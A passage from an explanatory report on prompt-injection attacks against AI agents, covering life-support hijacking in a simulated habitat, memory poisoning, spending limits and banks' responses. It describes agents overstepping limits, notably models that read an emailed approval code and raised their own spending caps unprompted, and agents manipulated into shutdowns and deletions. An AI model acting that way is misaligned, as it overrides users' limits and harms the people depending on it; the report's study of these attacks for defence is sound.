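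*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) tested a far more dangerous permission by putting agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. Josef Habdank, of the IT company DXC Technology, used a modified version of a simulator that came out of NASA research. The system prompt told each agent to keep a crew of four alive. Each agent worked for up to 24 shifts of four simulated hours and had to read the incoming sensor reports in every shift.

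From the seventh shift on, the attacker's text arrived with those reports. The attacker could not tamper with the sensors, the equipment or the simulator. For nine shifts, the attacker argued that keeping the crew alive wasn't this agent's task, without naming any equipment or asking for any change. The attacker then named the machines that remove carbon dioxide and make oxygen. The sensors stayed accurate, so an agent that switched the machines off could see the air getting worse and switch them back on at any time.

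Habdank also varied how the system prompt described the channel that carried the text. The prompt described the channel as carrying the agent's own assignments (trusted), messages from a peer, unverified text that was explicitly not an order (untrusted), or text that the agent should judge for itself (unlabelled). The table pools Habdank's results across two versions of the system prompt and counts the episodes (complete runs of the simulation) in which the agent switched off life support.

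| Model | Trusted | Peer | Unlabelled | Untrusted | Trusted, still off at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 32 of 33 | 12 of 45 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 17 | 16 of 33 |
| GPT-6 | 1 of 33 | Not run | 0 of 24 | Not run | 0 of 33 |

Claude Sonnet 5 did not switch off life support in any of 13 episodes, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 switched it off in 5 of 10. No agent switched it off in 38 full-length runs without an attack. Across the study, 35 episodes ended with the entire simulated crew dead and life support still off.

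The high figures in the trusted column assume that the attacker has already taken over a source the operator vouched for, because the system prompt told the agent to accept that channel as authoritative. Habdank did not estimate how hard such a takeover would be, so the figures don't show that these attacks are easy. They are best read as a warning about [BC] agents, which rely on trusted sources.

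The study's design also limits comparisons between models. Most conditions had six to 20 episodes. Habdank chose the scripts that had worked best in earlier trials, and in the main comparisons he gave each company's models the script that had already succeeded against that company's models. He did not adapt the scripts to GPT-6 or Grok 4.7, so attacks written for those models might work better. Some agents may also have acted differently because they suspected a simulation. In 75% of episodes, Grok 4.7 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning before any attack arrived, although it still cut life support every time under the trusted framing.

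In 70 of the 90 episodes with a shutdown, the agent worked out the harmful step for itself and cut life support before the text had named any equipment. Habdank calls this a derived-action trap. This is the most useful finding for designers, because a filter that looked for dangerous requests would have found none in the text that preceded most of the shutdowns.

GPT-4 seemed to hesitate more over the harmful-looking tools in *InjecAgent*, but in Habdank's tests under the trusted framing, GPT-5.6 agents followed a deadly request more often than a trivial one. They left life support off at the end of at least one shift in 13 of 17 episodes. In a matching attack that asked them only to skip a redundant check, they skipped it in 5 of 17. The two requests weren't equally easy to verify, since an agent could compare the claim about the check with its own instructions but had no direct way to confirm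 that another station had taken over the crew. Still, the results give developers no reason to rely on a model to refuse an action because it is serious.

GPT-5.6 restored life support at least once in 39 of its 48 episodes with a shutdown, often after the air had got worse, while the Grok models did so in only 1 of 36. The shutdown was reversible only while the crew was alive, and reversing it depended on the same model that the attacker had misled.

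Habdank recommends checking each action against the agent's standing duties at the moment it acts. The strictest version would be an interlock, ordinary software that refuses to shut off the last carbon dioxide remover while people are aboard. The crew would then still have breathable air, whatever an attacker persuaded the agent to believe. The simulated habitat had no such limit, so the worst an attack could do was kill everyone in it.

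### Influence that outlasts the session

A new session gives no protection if it loads the attacker's text from storage. Cline's agent ran on a machine that was deleted after each job, but the shared cache still carried files to the next process. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides such attacks into the stages of a malware infection, classifies the poisoned invitation as persistent because its text can take effect again, without a second attack, whenever the user asks about the calendar and the assistant retrieves that event.

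Attackers have more control if the agent saves a pointer to something they can edit. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents built on OpenClaw their own email accounts, chat access, lasting memory and command lines, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on a public site where the researcher could keep editing it.

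The researcher later added a list of banned members and special days when agents should behave in particular ways. When reminded to consult the document, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down and sent emails without permission. When asked to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. It also gave another agent the link without being told to, which could have spread the attacker's influence.

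The study was exploratory and reports no success rates, and one agent in it refused a series of cruder attempts, including instructions hidden in a picture. But those attempts had to work as soon as the agent read them. The text Ash linked to was harmless when Ash saved the link, and the harmful rules appeared later, so a check of what Ash had stored would have found only a web address.

Starting a new session removes hostile text from an agent's context, but it can also remove the agent's reasons to be suspicious. In another of the study's cases, a researcher took the display name of an agent's owner and asked for privileged actions. The agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of that exchange. There, the agent accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files.

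In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) measured how often a stored instruction persists into later sessions. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each running on three models from DeepSeek and Qwen. In the first session, the user gave the agent a document with a quiz question and asked for the answer. The document also contained an unrelated rule for the agent to remember, such as inviting a certain address to every new calendar event. In a later session, the user made a harmless request, such as creating an event. They used 360 documents (plain text, images and PDFs) and a simulated workspace, so no real data leaked.

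OpenClaw saved the rule in 73.7% of trials on average and Claude Code in 66.9%. In the later session, the rule caused a leak in 55.5% of trials with OpenClaw and 81.7% with Claude Code. The later trials must have started with the rule already in memory, since Claude Code's leak rate is higher than its save rate. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough chance that one document leads to a later leak, about 41% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code. The agents answered more than 80% of the quiz questions correctly, so the user had little reason to suspect the document.

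The researchers also had the agents, running on one of the DeepSeek models, answer up to five rounds of questions about clean documents before the test. With Claude Code, the calendar rule still worked 93.3% of the time after five rounds, down from 96.7%. With OpenClaw, the email rule's success rate fell from 36.7% to 10%. Huang and colleagues saw no consistent decline. All eight combinations ended lower than they started, but in half of them the drop was small enough that chance could explain it. In either case, a developer can't rely on ordinary use to remove the rule.

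They then added a reminder before and after each user request, with instructions not to save rules from outside sources or to act on stored ones without confirmation. In the calendar tests, this cut the share of PDFs that got a rule into Claude Code's memory from 83.3% to 6.7%. For plain text, the share fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference, and the later leak still occurred in 96.7% of trials with both agents.

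Huang and colleagues tested neither Claude nor GPT models, so these results don't show how those models would behave. All the attacks aimed to leak data, although most did so through a state-changing action such as adding a guest or editing a shared file. The method doesn't require the rule to be about data, so an attacker could presumably store one about deleting files.

The damage an agent can do by saving a note depends on what later sessions are allowed to do, even though saving a note seems minor and the user can delete it afterwards. If an agent reads strangers' documents in the morning and deploys code in the afternoon, and both sessions share a memory, a saved note can carry untrusted input from the first session into the second. Each session on its own might still satisfy Meta's rule. In OpenClaw, the agent can even edit its own operating instructions, which the software loads into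 the context at every turn.

OpenAI lists memory poisoning among the failures that companies should test for, and recommends isolating and reviewing stored context so that it can't silently redirect sensitive actions. A developer could give each job its own memory, or keep notes that came from outside marked as untrusted. Another option is to let the agent only draft notes, which ordinary software would save after the user agreed. Even the user's approval wouldn't have exposed the trick played on Ash unless someone had also asked who could edit the linked document.

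## How permission to spend money changes the risk

If an agent can make payments without anyone else's approval, hostile text can be enough to make it pay an attacker, even if no private data leaves the system. The attacker gets the money at once, and the victim's account statement shows exactly how much was lost. An attacker who steals a client list, by contrast, still has to find a use for it, and the victim may never learn how much the theft cost.

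Whether the victim can recover the money depends on how the agent paid. A cardholder can often dispute a purchase, but a cryptocurrency transfer usually involves no company that could reverse it. OpenAI's guide for companies lists sending funds among the effects that may be hard to contain or undo.

Software can count money, so designers can use a spending cap to limit the possible loss to an amount the user chooses in advance. This works only if the cap is enforced, and an agent may still make a payment below the cap that the user never wanted.

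### Able to pay and authorized to pay

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes a company's invoices. The agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The company may allow payments to that vendor, and the price may be within the agent's spending limit. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

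An employee would probably recognize the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional payment software would stop because the renewal matched none of its rules. But the agent may infer that renewing supports its task. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for anything new, so that routine invoices still go through without delay.

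This example involves no attacker, but an attacker could exploit the same gap. Suppose an agent that orders office supplies is allowed to spend up to $500 with an approved shop. A hostile product page on that shop's site could make it order $400 worth of printer ink that the company doesn't need. The order would pass checks on both the amount and the payee.

Sellers can also take advantage of an agent by overcharging it. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well agents spend money, included 26 adversarial tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26, and GPT-6 Luna passed two. On nine occasions, a seller tried to charge the agent a second time for the same data. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 always paid.

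Repeat charges and prices above the list price made up 112 of the 141 scams that the benchmark recorded. A spending cap would miss most of these charges if they were small, but ordinary software could catch them by comparing each request with past receipts and the published price. The benchmark paper recommends both checks, along with granting spending authority according to each model's measured performance. The checks seem safer to rely on, because a company that switches from one Claude model to another could still use its receipts but would have to measure performance again.

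### Agents that raised their own cap

In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* reported that nine of ten frontier models had bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps. The headline is misleading, because the nine-of-ten result involved no trick or attacker. The result comes from *I-HITL* (short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop"), a study by Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) at Cornell Tech and Yale.

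The researchers gave an agent access to the user's email, a web browser and a wallet run by the payments company Circle. The wallet held 10 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit. Its owner had capped spending at one cent per payment, one cent per day, 30 cents per week and a dollar per month. Changing a cap requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the account owner. The code is meant to confirm that a person approved the change, but this agent could read the inbox where it arrived. The setup was realistic, since personal agents often have access to email.

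The system prompt told the agent to act only on the user's instructions, to treat emails as data, and to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints. The task did not mention caps or codes. The researchers ran ten models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini and Claude families, each 20 times in each of three experiments.

| Agent's task | What was in the inbox | Result, counting models that did it in at least one of 20 runs |
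|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoices | Three honest invoices for one cent each | 9 of 10 raised the cap |
| Pay the invoices | The same invoices and an attacker's email encouraging the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 raised the cap |
| Summarize the inbox | Emails from an attacker posing as the user | 5 of 10 raised the cap and paid the attacker |

In the first experiment, only Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to raise the cap. It paid what the limit allowed and reported the remaining invoices to the user. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 needed three cents in total, but it requested a code, read it from the inbox, and raised the daily cap from one cent to $5 and the monthly cap to $50. It then told the user what it had done and offered to change the limits back.

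The agent had a partial excuse. The user had asked it to pay every invoice and had said that it would run without supervision, and Sonnet 5 described the old cap in its report as a default, as though nobody had chosen it. If the agent believed that, its mistake resembles the subscription renewal more than outright disobedience. Still, the system prompt instructed it to ask about conflicts, and Circle's email warned against sharing the code with anyone.

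"At least one of 20 runs" is a loose measure, because a model that raised the cap once counts the same as one that always did. Breckenridge and colleagues found that the rates varied widely and did not follow the models' general capability. Opus 5.5 never raised the cap in its 20 runs, but a model that raises it 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of the same result. A user whose agent has respected a cap for a few weeks can't be sure that it always will, especially if the user later changes models.

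Adding a hostile email to the invoice task didn't clearly make models raise the cap more often. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised it less often with the email than without it, because they flagged the email as a probable injection and deferred to the user. Their ability to spot an injection didn't stop them from raising the cap unprompted when the inbox was clean.

In the third experiment, the user asked only for a summary, so the payment had nothing to do with the task. The Qwen and DeepSeek models often paid the attacker, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so once. The newer Gemini model and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. The researchers refined the emails by trial and error but sent the same ones to every model, so an attacker who knew which model a victim used might do better.

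A spending cap gives little protection if the agent can edit it. Although the wallet's settings cap losses at a cent a day, a hijacked agent could raise the cap and lose the whole balance, so a designer estimating the possible damage should use the balance.

The researchers told Circle about their results in September. Circle's documentation now warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account that receives the codes, and tells them to enter the codes themselves. Breckenridge and colleagues think the warning is sensible but object that it leaves users responsible for protecting the inbox. An agent could still reach the inbox through a saved password or a browser that is already logged in.

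### Approvals that an agent can't forge

The weakness goes beyond email. Suppose that everything a person and a payment service send each other passes through a machine that the agent controls. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no approval procedure can then have both of these properties:

- Completeness: when an honest person approves a payment, the service accepts the approval.
- Approval-binding: the service never accepts an approval that the person didn't give.

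In the proof, the machine can read everything the service sends to the person and can send back anything the person could. It can therefore run its own copy of the person's side of the exchange and answer "yes" without showing the person the request. The service receives exactly what it would receive from a genuine approval, so if it accepts genuine approvals, it must accept this one too. The proof assumes that the person and the service start with no shared secret, but the machine could read any password the person typed on it.

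The solution is a trusted device that the agent can't control. The device must be able to either show the person something the agent can't read or receive something from the person that the agent can't forge. It also needs a link to the service on which the agent either can't read messages or can't forge them.

Codes sent by email or text message don't qualify, and neither do authenticator apps that generate six-digit codes, since a code is valid for any payment made in its time window. A security key with a button but no screen doesn't qualify either, because the person can't see which payment they are approving. Some hardware wallets with their own screens could qualify, given a suitable app. Countersign, the researchers' own phone app, also qualifies if the phone's operating system is sound. Even a qualifying device doesn't help if the person approves payments without reading them.

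### Comparing the limits

Whoever holds an ordinary wallet's private key controls everything in it. For this reason, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on blockchain payments between agents, argues that an agent should get delegated authority instead of the key, with spending caps, time limits, approved recipients and emergency revocation.

| Limit | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
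|---|---|---|
| Amount per payment | The size of each payment | Many small payments |
| Total per day or month | The loss in each period | A new loss every period until someone notices |
| Approved payees | Who receives the money | Unwanted orders, overcharging and repeat charges |
| Expiry time | How long the permission lasts | Any payment before it expires |
| Single-use credential, such as a card number that works once | The number of payments | One bad payment, up to the card's limit |
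| Separate account with a small balance | The total loss | Loss of the whole balance |

The amount limits work best together. If the daily cap is D, the monthly cap is M, the balance is B, and the user notices after d days in the same month, the loss can't exceed the smallest of B, M and D × d. With a $50 daily cap, a $500 monthly cap and $2,000 in the account, a user who notices after four days loses at most $200. A user who notices after three weeks loses at most $500, because the monthly cap is lower than three weeks of daily caps.

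An expiry time ends a spending permission even if the user forgets to revoke it. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026), Jordan Mauriello, the technology chief of the IT company SHI, says that people grant permissions to solve one problem and then forget to revoke them. He wants banks to withdraw such permissions automatically. OpenAI similarly recommends short-lived credentials that work only for one task and one destination.

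The best test of these limits covers restrictions on who can be paid. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to get money out of a simulated bank's payment agent. He ran them against 14 models, with and without ordinary software that checked each transfer against written rules before it went through. At the three levels where the rules allowed some recipients and not others, the models alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. The software still let 25,370 payments through at those levels.

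Uchibeke's company makes the kind of check he tested, but that matters less because software that compares a name with a list should get the answer right every time. His figures for permitted payments are more informative. At the level with one approved recipient, transfer caps and required audit codes, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of runs without the check. Uchibeke doesn't count these as failures, because the rules allowed documented payments to that recipient, but he cautions that a permitted payment doesn't prove the task was legitimate. The check could establish that the agent was able to pay, but not whether anyone had authorized it to.

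Where a limit is enforced also matters. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends enforcing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible and leaving questions of judgement to anomaly alerts, signed logs and people. Rules written into a blockchain are easier to enforce and inspect, but they can be rigid, expensive and too public for a company's private policies. Circle's cap was already well placed, on a remote service that refused payments above it, but the agent got past the cap by using the official procedure for changing it. A designer should therefore ask who can change a limit as well as who enforces it.

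### What a mandate proves

Limits apply before a payment, but if a customer disputes the payment afterwards, the companies involved need evidence of what the customer asked for. Aashis Luitel gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

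The retailer may have done nothing wrong. It received a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the agent provider's systems.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, tries to link an agent's purchases to the user's permission through "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what the user authorized. One type covers purchases the agent will make later on its own, and states what the user wants and any conditions, such as a maximum price. Another records the specific items and price the user approved. The signature lets others check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since.

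In a dispute, such records can show what information each participant received. If the agent paid $90 under a mandate that allowed at most $30, the customer has strong evidence against the charge, but if the payment fits the mandate, the evidence favours the seller.

A mandate can't show that the user understood what they signed. If hostile text leads an agent to propose the wrong purchase and the user approves it without looking, the signature is still valid. An attacker can also exploit a broad mandate. If a user authorizes any running shoes under $120, the agent could buy a worthless pair for $119 from the attacker's shop and still be within the mandate.

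A record also can't stop a payment by itself, so some company has to compare each charge with the mandate and refuse the ones that don't match. Luitel's requirements for accountability include a check before every action and records that link the user, the agent and the task across all the companies. In the shirt example, the provider would turn the request into limits that other systems could enforce, including a ban on purchases, and the user would confirm them before the agent started. Uchibeke tested a check of this general kind, but not Google's protocol, so his result of zero isn't evidence that payments made under a mandate are safe.

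A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the US standards agency NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegated authority. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require evidence that follows a transaction from one company to the next.

### How the banks responded

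In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can act for its users. Over the following weeks, several large US banks decided that outside agents should not move their customers' money. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) describe the banks' restrictions.

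| Bank or broker | Response in autumn 2026 | What customers may still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Doesn't let outside agents act inside accounts | Share read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions | Share limited read-only data through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents, which try to move money 10 to 20 times a week | Use read-only connections once Schwab finishes them |
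| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits while it works out liability | Approve money leaving the account themselves |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but new terms from 24 November | Use an agent at their own risk |

The main problem is the shared password. An agent that logs in as the customer has all of the customer's permissions, and the bank has no separate record of what the agent did. The bank is like Tymshare's operating system in Hardy's story, which could check the compiler's permission but not whose request the compiler was carrying out. A read-only connection gives the agent a narrower permission that the bank can recognize and withdraw.

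On 22 October, Axios reported that banks had found AI agents operating inside customer accounts, and that some had contacted call centres or seemed to go beyond their instructions. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which drew on Axios and Reuters, reported no confirmed cases of customers losing money. In many cases, customers had given the agents their logins, and a banking source told Reuters that such activity is not automatically unauthorized. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents even though it said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms. The reports don't establish that attackers had hijacked any of the agents.

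The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and an agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account paying 3% or more. The Paypers cites an estimate that matching a 3% rate would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. Their security concerns may still be valid, but a bank with this incentive might block agents that work well.

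An agent with read-only access can't make payments through that connection, but it could still leak the private financial data it holds. As the test at Bunq showed, an assistant that can only read and answer may also be able to steer a customer towards a phishing page. The read-only limit has to be enforced. Schwab plans to connect agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that MCP doesn't make a connection read-only, so the restriction will come from Schwab's own permissions.

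### Who bears the loss

From January 2027, JPMorgan Chase will, under its terms, treat a customer who gives an agent access as having authorized everything the agent does. Under its new terms, Wells Fargo treats every transaction that an agent starts as authorized by the customer and disclaims any duty to monitor agents.

These terms use "authorized" differently from the definition of an unauthorized action, which depends on what the person wanted the agent to do. If injected text made an agent send a customer's savings to a thief, the payment would be unauthorized under that definition, but the plain wording of both contracts would treat it as the customer's own. A bank that used its contract to count unauthorized payments would leave out payments like this one.

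It is unsettled whether the law will always support that reading. According to The Paypers, officials think the law may need clarifying on how customers authorize autonomous systems to make transactions and on who is liable when something goes wrong. National Law Review's advice to banks suggests some of the weak points. It advises them to put such terms in plain language where customers will see them, ideally when a customer is likely to be enabling an agent, and to make sure they can act when a customer withdraws permission. Bank of America is still developing its rules on who is liable for payments that an agent authorizes.

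Card issuers may compete to offer protection against mistaken purchases by agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that only American Express currently does. The article's main source, Aaron Painter, runs the identity-verification company Nametag, so he has a product to sell, but one of his suggestions requires no new technology or law. A customer can open a separate account for the agent and keep only a little money in it. If the balance is $200, and the bank doesn't cover overdrafts from the customer's other accounts, the agent can't lose more than $200 of the customer's money, whoever is liable.

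## Is unauthorized action now the larger harm?

The banks that restricted outside agents were worried mainly about what those agents might do with customers' money, and many security writers now rank unauthorized action above data theft. Whether they are right depends partly on what "larger" means, because one harm can be more common while the other does more damage each time. For either kind of harm, we can write:

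total harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average loss per success

None of the evidence below covers all three factors. Surveys of hostile web pages give some idea of what attackers try. Red-teaming competitions, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, measure how often attempts succeed, but hardly anyone has measured losses.

### An argument in four premises

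The case for unauthorized action runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents hold more permission to write and spend than they used to.
2. An unauthorized action needs fewer conditions than a leak.
3. Closing outward channels stops leaks but not actions.
4. The worst actions cost more than the worst leaks, or are harder to undo.
5. So unauthorized action is now the larger harm.

Agents are spreading. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from November 2025 in which 62% of organizations were experimenting with agents and 23% were scaling them up. People also supervise some agents less closely. In August 2026, according to Willison, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans, so fewer commands now wait for a user's approval. Neither fact shows how many agents can delete records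 or make payments, and the banks have been taking permission away. A bigger problem for the premise is that agents' permission to read has grown too. An agent that can update a customer database can nearly always read it, so the same new tool often worsens both leaks and unauthorized actions.

The premise about conditions rests on the earlier formulas, which list three conditions for a leak and two for an unauthorized action. The shorter list doesn't mean that more agents are open to unauthorized action, because that also depends on how common each condition is. Suppose that 100 assistants read text from strangers, that 70 of them can open both private files and web pages, and that 30 can delete, pay or deploy. Then 70 can leak data, but only 30 can take a damaging action. The shorter list does matter for an agent that already has a damaging tool, because its designer has fewer other conditions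 to remove to prevent an attack.

Vendors have usually responded to data theft by closing outward channels. Willison writes that they promptly fixed almost all the flaws behind the thefts on his list, mostly by blocking the route the data took. After such a fix, an agent can still corrupt the records it is connected to, as the clinic's assistant could. But closing outward channels prevents more actions than the premise suggests, since an agent with no route to the outside can't wire money, send phishing messages or publish a package. The premise works better as a forecast, because if vendors keep closing these channels and leave write tools alone, a growing share of the remaining harm will come from actions.

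We should compare the worst unauthorized actions with the worst leaks. Actions seem obviously more harmful if we compare an agent that cuts off life support with one that leaks a calendar, but a leak can be harder to reverse. OpenAI's guide for companies warns that disclosure "cannot always be undone". For example, a clinic with good backups can restore a deleted record but can't take back a diagnosis that a stranger has read.

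Stolen credentials are the most serious objection, because an attacker can use them to act. In the attack on Google's Antigravity coding tool, the default settings blocked access to the file that held the user's cloud keys, but the agent read the file through the command line and passed the keys to the attacker. As with Email-Bot's stolen password, the attacker no longer needs the agent, and the leak can do more damage than any single action the agent could have taken.

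Designers can weaken this objection. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that stolen credentials are of little use. OpenAI suggests that a separate service store credentials and keep them out of the agent's context window. The agent can then use a credential without reading it, so an attacker can misuse it only through the agent and within the limits of the agent's tools. The premise about severity is therefore more plausible for an agent built with these precautions than for one with passwords in its files.

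Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because none of them concerns what attackers want. An agent may be able to empty a bank account, but if most attackers are looking for customer lists, leaks could still do more harm in total.

### Exploits that researchers have reported

Willison has the longest record of working attacks that we can sort. His June 2025 post on the lethal trifecta names 17 products, and between September 2025 and July 2026 he discussed attacks on six more products or features. The table sorts all 23 by the harm researchers demonstrated.

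| Kind of product | Named in June 2025 | Discussed later | Harm demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Plugins, Google Bard, Mistral Le Chat, Grok, Claude's iOS app | Claude's web fetch tool | Leaks |
| Workplace and research assistants | Microsoft Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack, Writer.com, Amazon Q, Google NotebookLM, Google AI Studio | Notion, Salesforce Agentforce, Claude Cowork, Copilot Cowork | Leaks (Copilot Cowork also sent its user a message nobody had asked for) |
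| Coding tools | GitHub Copilot Chat, GitLab Duo, GitHub's official connector | Google Antigravity | Leaks (GitHub's connector also opened a pull request) |
| Browser agents | ChatGPT Operator | None | Leaks |

All 23 were leaks. At least two leaked data through a change the user hadn't authorized, but the change itself was never the main harm.

The count of 23 to 0 is not decisive, because Willison compiled the list to illustrate data theft, so an attack that only deleted files would not have qualified. Many of the early products were also chat assistants with few tools for changing anything, so researchers could demonstrate little except leaks. Researchers who looked for unauthorized actions have found them, for instance in the attacks on Gemini's home controls and in the flaw that Khan reported in Cline's issue-handling agent.

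Leaks are also easier to prove. A researcher can plant a fake secret in a test account and show that it reached a server log, without harming anyone. To demonstrate an unauthorized payment or deletion, the researcher has to actually carry one out, which few companies would want on a live system.

Bug bounties, rewards for reporting security flaws, also influence the public record. According to Willison, Google classed both data theft and code execution through Antigravity's browser agent as known issues, so researchers who reported them could not collect a reward. Anthropic paid Ayush Paul nothing for his attack on Claude. A public list of exploits therefore reflects what researchers chose to test and publish, and is weak evidence of what criminals do.

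### What attackers try to do

In March 2026, OpenAI said that attacks on ChatGPT "most often" target secrets in a conversation. This is the best evidence that leaks are still the more common aim, because companies that run assistants can see attacks that never become public.

It is also vague. OpenAI didn't say how many attacks the statement covered, over what period, or what share had other aims, and it didn't separate attacks by criminals from those researchers had developed and reported. The statement concerns ChatGPT, which holds many private conversations, so attackers would naturally go after those. An agent that manages a company's invoices would presumably attract a different kind of attacker. The statement also appears in a post explaining OpenAI's defence against leaks, where the company had no particular reason to discuss unauthorized payments or deletions. Companies generally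 choose which attacks to describe, and one that had seen customers lose money might well say less about it.

Anyone can search the open web, on the other hand, and security researchers did so in 2026. Google's researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month, mostly from the English-speaking web. They looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had a Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles quoting attacks.

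The real injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. Google found only a small number that aimed to steal data, and they were crude. It also found websites with injections meant to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's machine, though it thought its published example was unlikely to work. Google didn't publish counts or shares, but it repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

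*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorts the injections that the group's monitoring systems found on live web pages by aim. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe in the middle of a summary. Data destruction came next at 14.2%, followed by attempts to get an AI moderator to approve forbidden content, at 9.5%. Unit 42 also lists data theft and unauthorized payments, but neither made the top three, so each had a share of at most 9.5%.

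| Study | What it searched | Aimed at data | Aimed at money | Aimed at destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 to 3 billion archived pages per monthly snapshot | "A small number" | No separate category | Several sites, no share given |
| Unit 42 | Pages seen by its own monitoring, number not given | At most 9.5% | At most 9.5% | 14.2% |

Destruction was therefore at least one and a half times as common as theft of sensitive information in Unit 42's data. The gap may be smaller if theft of a system's hidden instructions is included, since Unit 42 counts that separately and it could also account for up to 9.5%. The sample may also be small. The three published shares are very close to 6, 3 and 2 out of 21, as we would expect if the chart covered only a few dozen cases.

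Unit 42 also describes 12 cases in detail. Four tried to get an agent to spend money, including one in which hidden text on a page told the agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Two tried to destroy data, and one tried to extract a company's contact details. The other five sought better rankings, reviews or job prospects, or just wasted the agent's time. Unit 42 picked these cases as illustrations, so the four-to-one ratio of spending to data theft isn't an estimate for the web as a whole. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a similar mix of financial fraud, data destruction, theft of access keys and denial of service.

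The web studies seem to contradict OpenAI because they cover different attackers. Some people put destructive instructions on their own pages to retaliate against AI systems for copying their work, and gain nothing if the instructions succeed. One of Unit 42's two destruction cases also included an instruction to stop scraping the site. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares Google's findings with Forcepoint's, also mentions injections that both deter AI agents and start a destructive action. A thief who wants secrets from one company would do better to email its AI assistant, and neither a public web archive nor a web monitor would record that email.

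The search method is also more likely to find crude attacks. Google and Forcepoint both looked for stock phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. A search for those phrases would probably have missed the staff-restructuring email that fooled ChatGPT in 2025.

Both studies also count attempts, not successes. Unit 42 described a page where a scam advertiser had hidden 24 injections to get past an AI reviewer, but it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed system. Google expects attempts to rise because attackers now have more to gain. Until recently, even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. If Google is right, attempts at unauthorized action should increase as agents become better at their legitimate work.

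### How often attempts succeed

The large competitions are better evidence on success rates, because many people attacked the same systems and the organizers knew how many attempts failed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reported leaks and prohibited actions separately. In this month-long contest in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The organizers built 44 scenarios with simulated tools and offered $171,800 in prizes. In one scenario, a medical clerk agent had to keep each patient's records from other patients.

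| What the attacker tried to cause | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited action through a tool | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited content, such as malicious code | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Pursuit of a harmful objective | 7.0% | Not reported | 7.0% |

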